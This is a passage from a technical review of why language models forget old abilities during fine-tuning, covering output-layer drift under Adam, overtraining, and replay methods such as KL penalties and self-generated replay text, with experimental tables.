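The comparison between 20 and 17,000 tokens per weight has a weakness, because the briefly trained model had learned less English and so had less to forget. In a second experiment, Marek and colleagues removed this difference by using models of several sizes, all pretrained to the same loss. They fine-tuned each on Spanish until it reached a target loss or had run for 100 epochs. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, the small models failed to reach the target, and the larger models forgot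 less. Fine-tuning on mathematics gave similar results, although there the penalty reduced forgetting far more than extra size did.

These results are good evidence that capacity sets a limit, but Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it directly. A larger model that reaches the same loss after less training may also differ in other ways, such as the curvature of its loss. Most of their models were also small, with 46 million weights or fewer.

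### Long pretraining and fragile weights

Larger models can also perform worse after fine-tuning if they were pretrained for longer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After the researchers fine-tuned both to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of following instructions and 2% lower on science questions. On the whole, it did about as well as a version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

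A 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens. This fits the capacity explanation, since 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per weight for that model and 3,000 per weight for OLMo-1B. The versions of OLMo-1B all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as training length. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and the reversal appeared again.

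However, they also found that models pretrained for longer were more fragile even when they weren't fitting new information. Adding the same amount of random noise to their weights did more damage. Peng and colleagues had found random changes almost harmless, but their networks were trained on small image tasks and probably had much more spare capacity.

Springer and colleagues use a simplified network to explain why more pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first, and fine-tuning can only disturb features it has already learned. Suppose a weak feature should have strength 1 for the old data, and fine-tuning on the new data pushes any learned version of it to 3. On the old data, a network that never learned the feature has a loss of 1² = 1 from it. A network that learned it perfectly before fine-tuning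 ends up with a loss of (3 − 1)² = 4. This result depends on the new task requiring a very different strength for the feature.

Watts and colleagues have the best evidence that capacity doesn't fully explain forgetting. They compared ordinary pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights around which the loss stays low. Their 60-million-weight models trained on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per weight. After fine-tuning on code to the same loss, the loss on the old data had risen by about 0.5 for a model pretrained the ordinary way and about 0.1 for one pretrained with SAM. SAM's advantage remained among models with equal pretraining loss. All the models had the same number of weights, but the loss on the old data curved less in the direction in which fine-tuning moved the SAM models.

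They also trained an existing OLMo-2-1B model on a further 50 billion tokens with SAM. It then forgot 31% less than the ordinary version after fine-tuning on mathematics, but showed no improvement on a music dataset. They do not know why.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also find evidence that a lack of room is not the only cause of forgetting. In four models of a billion weights, copies fine-tuned at a higher learning rate forgot more than copies fine-tuned to the same new loss at a lower rate. If a lack of room were the only cause, the copies should have forgotten about equally. The researchers attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, which lets a model settle where its loss is more sharply curved.

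It is less clear how often longer pretraining harms fine-tuned models at ordinary training lengths. In *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), models with a billion weights improved little beyond 80 to 160 pretraining tokens per weight. After fine-tuning on mathematics, accuracy on other reasoning tasks was 25.6% for a model pretrained on 160 tokens per weight and 24.8% for one pretrained on 320, using a majority vote over 16 answers. With a single answer per question, the model with longer pretraining did slightly better. Developers who train small models on thousands of tokens per weight have more reason to worry, and these are the models that outsiders are most likely to download and adapt.

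### Tokens that the new text never uses

The loss is computed only on the new data, but it still affects the vocabulary of the old data. At every position, the model spreads its probability over all tokens, and the loss penalises any probability given to the wrong ones. During training on Korean text, the wrong tokens include nearly every English word at nearly every position.

Han and colleagues worked out what this does to the model's output layer. The layer holds one row of weights, w_t, for each token t. The model multiplies this row by h, the vector it has computed for the context, to get the token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities p_t. The gradient of the loss for a row is

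∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1) h if t is the correct next token
∂L/∂w_t = p_t h otherwise

A common Korean token is correct at some positions and wrong at others, so training pushes its row in both directions. A token that never occurs in the new text is always wrong, so every push lowers its score in contexts like the current one. If the model gives that token a probability p_t of one in a million, the push is tiny, and with plain gradient descent the row would hardly move.

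Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight separately:

step = −η [ m / (√v + ε) + λθ ]

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The constant ε is normally 10⁻⁸ and keeps the division stable. The last term shrinks the weight slightly towards zero and had no clear effect on the results. When the gradient keeps the same sign and size, m is about as large as √v, and the step is √v / (√v + ε) times the learning rate. Gradients that change sign largely cancel in m but not in v, so they produce smaller steps.

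This is why tiny but consistent gradients matter. For an output weight with √v = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the fraction is 5/6, or 0.83, so the row of an absent token moves at almost full speed despite its tiny gradient. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the fraction falls to about 0.0005 and the row barely moves. Over 120 training steps, the weights with the smallest gradients moved in nearly a straight line, and their final distance from their starting points was 67% to 90% of the total distance they had travelled. Weights with the largest gradients mostly went back and forth.

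The output-layer rows for tokens absent from the new data also tend to move in the same direction. When Han and colleagues trained three models on Korean, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the movement of these rows, compared with 3% to 13% for rows of common tokens. When the model is used on English again, the correct words start with lower scores than before. The input layer avoids this problem because a token that never appears in the input receives no gradient there. After training, 35% to 51% of input weights had never received a gradient, while every output weight had.

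### The freezing experiments

To find out how much forgetting this drift causes, Han and colleagues repeated the Korean training while holding one group of weights at its original values. They grouped weights by location (the input layer, the output layer, and the body between them) and by typical gradient size.

Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of forgetting in five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and the models learned Korean as well as before. Freezing the corresponding input weights removed almost none. The body has few weights with such small gradients, so an equal number of body weights was also frozen, starting with those that had the smallest gradients. This removed 0.4% to 12% of forgetting.

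The paper's title says that forgetting "lives in" the output layer, which is too strong, because half or more of it remained after the freeze. Freezing body weights with larger gradients removed as much as 57% of forgetting but usually reduced learning substantially, since most of the new learning also happens in these weights. In OLMo-2-1B, however, one such freeze removed a quarter of forgetting and reduced learning by only 1%. The output layer stands out because freezing it for the tokens concerned loses nothing useful.

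### Predicting the damage from token counts

If absent tokens cause much of the damage, counting tokens before training should help predict it. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in old-domain text whose correct next token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. Each cell in the table gives the vocabulary deficiency, then the forgetting in nats after training on 40 million tokens.

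| Model | Mathematics | Code | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 33.9%, 0.043 | 55.9%, 0.080 | 63.2%, 0.657 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.9%, 0.056 | 55.9%, 0.083 | 63.2%, 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.6%, 0.026 | 52.5%, 0.181 | 61.3%, 0.626 |

The order is the same in all three models, but the comparison covers only three collections of text, and Korean differs from English in more than its tokens. The jump from code to Korean is also partly due to the learning rate. Han and colleagues used the rate at which each model learned most, which for Korean was about three times the rate for code. At the lower rate, training on Korean would have made Pythia-410M forget only about a quarter as much, or some 0.16 nats, while learning almost as much. When the same model trained on code at the higher rate, it forgot 0.325 nats. With the rates matched, Korean causes about twice as much forgetting as code,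 rather than the eight times shown in the table.

The count does not predict how much a given model will forget. Across ten combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between deficiency and forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold for success that Han and colleagues had set in advance. The count is best used to compare candidate datasets for one model, and it requires no training.

### Slowing the output layer

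The remedy is to raise ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only, which requires no old data or list of absent tokens. Han and colleagues tested it on Korean with eight models of 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven whose training was stable, it removed 39% to 68% of forgetting. For example, forgetting fell from 0.101 to 0.035 nats in Pythia-12B and from 1.137 to 0.689 nats in OLMo-2-1B. Freezing the rows of rare tokens, or updating a row only when its token appeared in the batch, gave nearly the same result, so the benefit comes from keeping these rows fixed.

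The largest models forgot little even without the remedy, but 40 million tokens is a tiny amount of training for a model with 12 billion weights. When Han and colleagues continued training Pythia-12B from 40 million to 160 million tokens, its forgetting rose from 0.044 to 0.076 nats. The remedy removed 76% of the forgetting at 40 million tokens and 84% at 160 million.

Lower loss corresponded to better benchmark performance. In Pythia-6.9B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 65.9% to 62.7% after training on mathematics, but only to 65.4% when ε was raised to 10⁻⁵. These runs also included 1% old data. Combining old data with a higher ε worked better than using either alone. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, including 1% old text removed 28% of forgetting, raising ε removed 70%, and doing both removed 80%.

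Han and colleagues also compared the change in ε with common alternatives, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and Korean text. The percentages are relative to an ordinary run, and a negative number in the second column means the model forgot more.

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| ε raised on the output layer | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| Rows of rare tokens frozen | 70.7% | −1.4% |
| Strong penalty on distance from the original weights | 64.3% | −15.4% |
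| KL penalty, weakest setting | 96.5% | −95.3% |
| Constant, very low learning rate | 98.8% | −53.8% |
| Lowest six layers frozen | −2.5% | −11.4% |
| LoRA | 12.0% | −27.1% |

The poor result for the KL penalty seems to contradict Marek and colleagues, who prevented forgetting with one. The results probably differ because the two groups applied the penalty to different text. Han and colleagues could not use old data, so they apparently applied it to the Korean text itself, which holds the model to its original predictions on the text it is supposed to learn. Even the weakest setting they tried blocked nearly all learning, so a much weaker one might have done better.

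LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them. How it compares with ordinary training depends on the learning rate used for the ordinary run. The ordinary run in the table used a moderate learning rate and forgot 0.137 nats, while LoRA forgot 0.121. Ordinary training learned most at a higher rate, where it forgot 0.629 nats. LoRA forgot 81% less and learned 38% less than that run.

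LoRA normally leaves the output layer frozen, which limits forgetting. When Han and colleagues trained that layer too, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. Raising ε for the layer reduced it to 0.252. The low-rank additions also protect the model. In TinyLlama-1.1B, ordinary training with a frozen output layer at LoRA's very high learning rate produced 5.13 nats of forgetting, compared with 0.06 for LoRA. At a normal learning rate, freezing TinyLlama's output layer worked as well as raising ε, with forgetting of 0.188 and 0.187 nats respectively.

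### Why repair afterwards fails

Subtracting the shared direction from the rows of absent tokens, to undo their drift, recovered less than 5% of the forgetting. This is surprising if the drift causes so much forgetting. Removing the direction completely also reduced the new learning by between 8% and 134%, where a reduction above 100% means that the model ended up worse at Korean than when it started.

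Han and colleagues explain this by compensation. Other changes during training partly offset the rows' drift, and an edit that removes the drift leaves those changes with nothing to offset. They tested this by keeping the shared drift and removing the rest of the movement in the same rows. Forgetting became 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, so the rest of the movement had been protecting old abilities. They looked for similar compensation in the body of the network, but the evidence fell short of the threshold they had set beforehand.

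Moving every weight part of the way back to its original value works better, because it reduces the drift and the compensation together. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, going 5% of the way back reversed 11% of the forgetting and lost 1% of the learning, while going halfway reversed 81% of the forgetting and lost 30% of the learning. These runs included 1% old data. This method may help someone who already has a damaged model, but preventing the drift sacrifices less learning.

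### Limits of the output-layer explanation

The results vary between training runs. Han and colleagues repeated the Korean experiment on Pythia-410M with six random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the data. The remedy removed between 5% and 47% of the forgetting and changed learning by between −33% and +17%. In two of the six runs, it removed little of the forgetting and the model also learned less Korean. The average change in learning was +11% with three seeds but −7% with six.

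Raising ε also fails when the learning rate is too high. At the rate where Pythia-160M learned the most Korean, it made forgetting 22% worse, while at a tenth of that rate it removed about 73% of the forgetting. In other models, the benefit similarly declined at high rates, where ordinary training was breaking down, so a good setting of ε can't replace a sensible learning rate.

The change in ε also helps little when the new data uses the old vocabulary. Han and colleagues trained three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, and the change removed only 6% to 15% of forgetting. On a Korean version of Alpaca, it removed 30% to 43%. Forgetting after the English instructions occurred mainly in the body of the network. Raising ε in the body removed about a third of this forgetting in two models, with no loss of learning in Qwen2.5-0.5B but a 6.7% loss in Pythia-1.4B. The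 same body weights are usually used for both old and new abilities, so slowing their updates also slows learning. Most narrow English datasets are closer to Alpaca than to its Korean version, so this explanation accounts for only a small part of the forgetting they cause.

The mechanism depends on an optimizer that scales up tiny gradients separately for each weight. Muon, a newer optimizer, does not scale its steps this way, and Han and colleagues did not test it. It could avoid the drift or cause forgetting in some other way.

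### Models used only for their embeddings

An embedding comes from the vectors that a model computes before its output layer. If the input and output layers are separate, the output-layer rows for tokens absent from the narrow data could change a lot without affecting any embedding. A rise of half a nat in the language-model loss might therefore overstate the damage to the embeddings, since much of it could come from changes in the output layer.

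Drift in the output layer could affect embeddings in two ways. First, some models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, use the same table of weights for input and output, so when the row for an English token drifts during Korean training, the model also processes that token differently as input. Second, if the body of the model adjusts to the drifting output layer, the embeddings would change too, although the experiments could not establish that the body adjusts. Han and colleagues measured loss and benchmark accuracy and did not test embeddings.

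The mechanism cannot apply to contrastive training, which has no output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary, so it does not explain the losses that Chen and Wu found in their search model or those in the Romanian support assistant. It could contribute to the loss on old text when someone continues masked-token training on molecules or climate reports, because that objective scores every token, but it would have little effect on a classifier built on the embeddings.

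For embeddings, the general argument about shared weights and curvature and the forgetting that Han and colleagues found in the body matter most. Measuring directly how far the internal vectors move is also more informative than the loss. Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between the main directions of variation in a model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning. The angle grew fastest in the first steps of training. Among copies fine-tuned to the same loss, it was larger for those trained with higher learning rates. A larger angle doesn't prove that the embedding is worse, but any program that relies on the old vectors is more likely to fail.

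A model's output may also deteriorate long before its internal vectors do. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using the missing rules, but their internal vectors retained information about those rules until much later in fine-tuning. If this also holds for ordinary text, a model could write badly about its old subjects after a short fine-tune but still provide good embeddings for them. A test of its written answers would then overstate the damage to a search program or property predictor that uses those embeddings.

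## Mixing old data back in during continued training

In the two-weight example, adding the old loss to the objective steered training towards changes that cost the old data little. Replay does the same in real training. The training program draws a share p of its examples from old data and the rest from new data, so the average loss becomes

L = (1 − p) × L_new + p × L_old

Replay adds a term to the training loss for retaining old data, and the term's weight depends on how much old data is in the mix. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes replay as shifting the point where training settles.

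Anyone who uses replay has to decide how much old data to add, where to get it and what loss to apply to it. Researchers disagree most about the amount, recommending anywhere from 1% to 60% of the mix.

### The forgetting law

Bethune and colleagues measured the effect of p in 1,500 runs. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and continued training each of them on 12 kinds of text. For each kind they used five amounts of new text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five shares of old data: 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. They then fitted one formula to the rise in loss on the old data:

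rise = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

Here D is the number of distinct new tokens and N the number of weights. The other five letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. With more new text, the loss on unseen examples takes longer to reach its lowest point, so the model changes more and forgets more. Larger models forget less. Because of the factor 1 + Bp, mixing in old data has the same effect on forgetting as adding weights. For scientific preprints B is 544, so a model trained with 1% old data forgets as if it had 6.4 times as many weights.

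For the model with 109 million weights and 3 million tokens of preprints, the constants are A = 1523, β = 0.30, α = 0.74 and E = 0.06. The paper does not state the units of N and D, but plain counts give plausible values. Without old data, the first term is 0.15 and the loss rises by 0.21 nats. With 1% old data, the first term is 0.04 and the loss rises by 0.10 nats. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, all with 3 million new tokens.

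| New text | Weights | Rise with no old data | With 1% | With 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 41 million | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Scientific preprints | 109 million | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Scientific preprints | 1.27 billion | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics problems | 109 million | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| English Wikipedia | 109 million | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Old data helps most where the new text is least like the pretraining text. B is 9,135 for the mathematics problems but 287 for Wikipedia. Old data also helps small models much more than large ones, which forget little even without it.

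No share of old data brings the rise in old loss below E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate. Continued training used a constant rate about three times the final pretraining rate, which undid some of the benefit of ending pretraining at a low rate. Even further training on old data alone would then raise the old loss a little. E is thus probably not damage from the new data, and gradually lowering the learning rate during continued training might remove some of it.

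The abstract's claim that 1% old data prevents forgetting is too strong, because in the worked example it only halves the rise in loss. A small rise can also mean a lot of lost training, because the loss falls very slowly late in pretraining. The researchers estimate that smaller models trained on preprints lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and the runs behind that estimate seem to have included 1% old data.

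The law fits the loss on old data with an average error of 0.49%, measured as a share of the whole loss and not of the rise. On a loss of 3 nats, that error would be about 0.015 nats, which is small compared with a rise of 0.2 nats but not with a rise of 0.04. The law is still useful for planning because a fit to small runs can predict larger ones. Bethune and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 334 million weights trained on up to 3 million new tokens, and it predicted the old-data loss of larger models trained on more text to within 0.83%. Training the 334-million-weight model took less than half an hour on four graphics processors, while the largest model took up to seven hours on eight.

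### Why so little old data can help

It is surprising that adding 1% old data helps much. In the two-weight example, it lowers the final old loss only from 5.05 to 4.17. For 1% old data to remove three quarters of the increase in old loss, the old loss would have to curve about a hundred times as sharply as the new loss along the direction the weights move.

Peng and colleagues found that training on a new task moves the weights disproportionately along the steepest directions of the old loss. The gradient from the new examples also shrinks as the model memorises them, while the gradient from the old data grows as the model moves away from its starting point. A small weight on the old loss may therefore be enough to balance the two gradients.

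The amount of old text needed is also small in absolute terms. In a typical run with 1% old data, the loss on new text reached its lowest point after about 1,800 steps, when the model had trained on only 600,000 old tokens. Bethune and colleagues tested how many distinct old tokens were necessary by limiting the supply for their smallest model to between 32,000 and 3.2 million. Very few were enough when there was little new text. With more new text, the run lasted longer and repeated the same old passages so often that the model overfitted to them, and its loss on other old text rose.

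Replay here means training on fresh samples from the old sources, not repeatedly on a small stored set. A long run therefore needs a larger and more varied supply of old text, even if old text stays at 1% of each batch.

Mixing in 1% old data removed only about a quarter of the forgetting after Korean training in one model. Han and colleagues advise combining replay with a higher ε on the output layer when the new data lacks much of the old vocabulary.

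### Larger shares for longer training

Qi and colleagues used far more new text than Bethune's group. They took a model with a billion weights, pretrained on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, and continued training it on 50 billion tokens of either mathematics alone or mathematics mixed with the original kind of text. They then fine-tuned every version on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of a standard set of grade-school word problems.

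| Old tokens | Mathematics tokens | Old share of the mix | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No continued pretraining | | | 6.04% |
| 0 | 50 billion | 0% | 19.27% |
| 1.6 billion | 48.4 billion | 3.2% | 16.21% |
| 8 billion | 42 billion | 16% | 21.01% |
| 16 billion | 34 billion | 32% | 15.22% |

The paper recommends a replay budget of "around 5%" without stating what it is 5% of. The best mixture had 8 billion old tokens, which is 5% of the 160 billion used in pretraining but 16% of the continued-training mix. Someone who reads the recommendation as a share of the mix would use less than a third of the amount that worked best.

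The scores are only weak evidence for a best amount of old data. The original GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, and with about that many, a score near 20% has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so the gap between 21.01% and 19.27% could be chance. The gaps to the other two mixtures are less likely to be chance, but the pattern is odd, since a little old data did worse than none and more of it did better.

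A shortage of mathematics data also doesn't explain the low score with 16 billion old tokens. In a separate series with 8 billion old tokens throughout, scores rose until the mathematics data reached about 32 billion tokens, then levelled off, so the 34 billion in this mixture should have been enough. Differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern.

The evidence that replay reduced forgetting is better because it comes from a direct test of old abilities, whereas the GSM8K-Platinum scores measure how well the model learned the new subject. Before fine-tuning the models, Qi and colleagues also tested them on six sets of questions about common sense and elementary science. Accuracy fell gradually as the amount of mathematics data grew, but versions trained with 8 billion tokens of old data scored higher than those without at every amount.

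### Measuring how much old data a model needs

Trying many mixtures takes a lot of compute, so Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, looked for a way to choose one with less. They compute the weight update that a given mixture would produce, then check the loss on the old data after steps of different sizes in that direction. The smallest step size that raises the old loss is the critical learning rate for that mixture. Finding it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A low critical rate means that the old loss curves sharply in the direction of the update.

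They applied the method to the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, using mixtures of its general web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the measured curvature was ten times as high for the web text as for the other test data. Adding web text reduced it, but when the mixture was almost all web text, the curvature rose for mathematics and other tests, which then limited the step size. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, the mixture that allows the largest step without harming performance on any of the tests.

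The researchers checked this by training the model on a billion tokens of each mixture at several learning rates. They measured mathematics with GSM8K and general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Mathematics improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but those settings lowered MMLU scores. The best balance came with about 60% web text and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The same measurement on the fuller mixture used by OLMo-2's developers also pointed to 60% web text, compared with the 47% they chose.

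This is far from 1%, but Kalra and colleagues set a stricter standard. They wanted to improve mathematics without lowering MMLU scores, and they trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of mathematics. Bethune and colleagues used at most 30 million tokens, stopped as soon as the model began to overfit, and accepted a small rise in loss on the old data. The curvature method also estimates the effect of only one step from the starting weights, so its agreement with the billion-token runs is encouraging but does not guarantee a good mixture for a run fifty times as long.

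The share of old data a model needs may vary during training, in which case any fixed share is at best an average. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the mixture as training proceeds, favouring new examples from which the model still has much to learn and old examples on which its performance has slipped. Across several models and domains, the method matched or beat the best fixed mixtures at balancing learning and forgetting, and nobody had to choose a share beforehand. It replayed more old data as forgetting appeared, mostly the kinds of text that the model forgot most easily.

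### Replay text that the model writes itself

Anyone who lacks the original pretraining data must find or make a substitute. Marek and colleagues made theirs by sampling text at random from a frozen copy of the original model. Because a language model learns to imitate its training text, these samples should resemble the pretraining data.

The first experiment used a model with 2 million weights that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. It retained all four when a copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new stage and those examples were added to the training data.

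They then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replay greatly reduced forgetting, and replaying text the model had generated worked as well as replaying real pretraining text. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning and still forgot more.

Generating replay text is harder with a model trained to follow instructions, because it has learned to write answers but usually not users' questions, and no list of questions would cover everything in its pretraining. Marek and colleagues solved this by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document. The model generated ordinary web material, such as a clinical trial title, an account of Cinderella's origins and the first lines of a Python program. This suggests that later training had not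 removed its ability to reproduce its pretraining text.

Replay also affects the choice of learning rate. In models with 6 million weights, a low rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting both with and without replay, but it took proportionally more steps to learn the same amount of Spanish. With replay, a high rate reached the same Spanish loss much sooner and still avoided most of the forgetting. Replay adds computation to every step, but it can shorten the run.

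### Next-token loss and the KL penalty

The simplest loss for replay text is the next-token loss used in pretraining. The alternative is the KL penalty. At each position in the replay text, it is

KL = Σₜ q_t × ln(q_t / p_t)

where q_t is the probability the original model gave to token t and p_t the probability the current model gives it. The penalty is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they diverge.

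The next-token loss and the KL penalty have different gradients for the output layer. The next-token loss gives the correct token's row a gradient of (p_t − 1)h and every other row a gradient of p_t h, where h is the context vector. The KL penalty gives each row a gradient of (p_t − q_t)h. Suppose the original model gave the next token a probability q_t of 0.2. At the start of fine-tuning p_t is also 0.2, so the next-token loss gives that token's row a gradient of −0.8h, while the KL penalty gives it a gradient of zero. The KL penalty therefore keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's on any text, while the next-token loss trains the model to predict the text itself.

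The next-token loss and the KL penalty agree on average if the original model wrote the replay text. The token with probability 0.2 then comes next in 20% of cases, and the pushes from the next-token loss cancel: 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. They do not cancel exactly in any one batch, so the next-token loss gives a noisier signal, which is probably why it did slightly worse than the KL penalty in the mathematics experiment.

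When applied to text from another source, the two losses can have opposite effects. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips that is probably rare in the model's pretraining data. Llama's pretraining data is unpublished, so they used pretraining text from OLMo 3 instead. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three sets of questions about science and general knowledge.

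The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both the substitute text and the model's own text. The next-token loss on the substitute text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay.

Marek and colleagues suggest that, because of the next-token loss, the model had to learn the OLMo text as well as the Verilog. Replay text that the model has not seen is itself off-distribution, so training on it can damage old abilities as other unfamiliar data can. They did not test this possible explanation, for example by varying how closely the replay text resembled Llama's own training data.

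Substitute text can reduce forgetting. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters forgot much less during LoRA fine-tuning when the mix included an approximation of their old data, even without a KL penalty. Using both worked best. With a KL weight of 0.001, the models forgot on average less than a seventh as much as with ordinary LoRA and learned the new task equally well. With a weight of 0.01, they forgot almost nothing but learned the new task slightly less well.

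LoRA may explain part of the difference from the Verilog result, since it also limits how far the substitute text can move the model. How closely the substitute resembles the original data probably matters too. In practice, a KL penalty is safer when the source of the replay text is uncertain. The penalty adds computation, because it requires running the frozen original model on the replay text or storing its predictions.

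### One thousand texts for fifteen tasks

A company may adapt the same model to one task after another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GeRe*, tested whether one small set of general text could protect a model from forgetting throughout such a series. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 15 tasks in turn, including judging reviews, sorting news by topic and answering questions about a passage. Each time, they replayed the same 1,000 texts, picked at random from a public imitation of the first Llama model's pretraining data. They kept no examples from the earlier tasks.

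They compared several losses on the replay text. The KL penalty applies to the model's predictions, but two others apply to the vector that the model computes just before its output layer. One is the squared distance between the current vector and the original one. The other, their own method, lets each coordinate of the vector move within a range. To set the ranges, they computed each coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the 1,000 texts in the original model, then divided its scale into low, middle and high ranges at one standard deviation either side of the mean. A coordinate adds to the loss only if it leaves its original range. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation 1, a coordinate can fall from 1.8 to 1.1 without penalty, but a fall to 0.7 adds 0.3 to the loss.

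In the table, MMLU measures general knowledge after all 15 tasks, and the task score is the average accuracy on those tasks. All the replay runs included the next-token loss.

| Loss on the replay text | MMLU, full fine-tuning | Tasks, full fine-tuning | MMLU, LoRA | Tasks, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 38.3 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 73.4 |
| Next-token loss only | 50.5 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 75.5 |
| With KL penalty | 51.0 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
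| With squared distance | 60.7 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
| With ranges | 60.7 | 74.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |

The original model scored 66.5 on MMLU. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, lowered that score by 28 points without replay. Ordinary replay recovered about 12 of those points, and adding penalties that hold the internal vectors in place recovered about 22. The vector penalties also almost doubled the task score, although the replay text was unrelated to the tasks. A model trained on all 15 tasks at once scored 81.0 on them.

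The model probably still had some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost, but could not access it. Accuracy on two earlier tasks fell sharply after the model learned a task whose instructions did not list the possible answers, then recovered as the model learned tasks with the usual kind of instructions. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as temporary confusion about the format.

The KL penalty's poor results call for some caution because the researchers did not tune its weight, which was 4 in the table's full fine-tuning runs, compared with 100 for the vector penalties. But the squared-distance penalty gave a task score of 67.5 even at a weight of 1, so the weights alone do not explain the gap. With LoRA, the differences were much smaller, and the simplest replay gave the highest task score.

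The share of replay data also varied widely, because the set of 1,000 texts stayed fixed while the tasks differed in size. The texts made up 80% of the examples for the smallest task, which had 250 examples of its own, and about 7% for the largest, which had 14,000. Putting four replay texts in every batch of 64 gave no consistent improvement.

Holding the internal vectors in place should interest people who use a model for its embeddings. A KL penalty protects the model's predictions, but search programs and property classifiers use its embeddings. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test embeddings, and their penalty applies to each token's vector, not to the single vector that summarises a whole text.

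Among the embedding experiments, the Romanian support assistant comes closest to replay, since its document search recovered after Mușetoiu added document pairs to the training data. Wilson and colleagues did not try replay on SELFIES-TED, though its two source databases are public. If old molecules made up 1% of the training examples, a run of 50 epochs on 100 molecules would include only about 50 old ones. That seems too few to represent a billion molecules, so such a short run probably needs a much larger share.

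### Replay in a 120-billion-weight model

Most replay experiments use small models, but *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes an applied case at a much larger scale. Locai Labs, a British company, adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion weights, to work better in a computer terminal, use Welsh and reflect British customs. It trained the model using LoRA, with one pass through the data.

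Three of the nine datasets were replay data: the original model's answers to chat prompts, its step-by-step reasoning, and part of the data its developers had used for instruction training. Together they made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the records of terminal sessions were very long. However, training used sequences of 2,048 tokens, so many of those records were probably cut or split.

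The adapted model scored 52.7% on a set of terminal tasks, up from 43.6%, and 61.25% on a Welsh version of MMLU, up from 56%. Its GSM8K score rose from 93.56% to 94.01%, and its scores on two tests of instruction following stayed the same or rose. With reasoning switched on, it completed 53.8% of the harmful tasks in a safety test, down from 55.4%.

Drayson credits replay for the stable GSM8K score, but the report includes no version of the large model trained without replay. LoRA and a low learning rate may have been enough to preserve the score. GSM8K also tests only a narrow part of the model's abilities, and the 0.45-point difference is about six questions.

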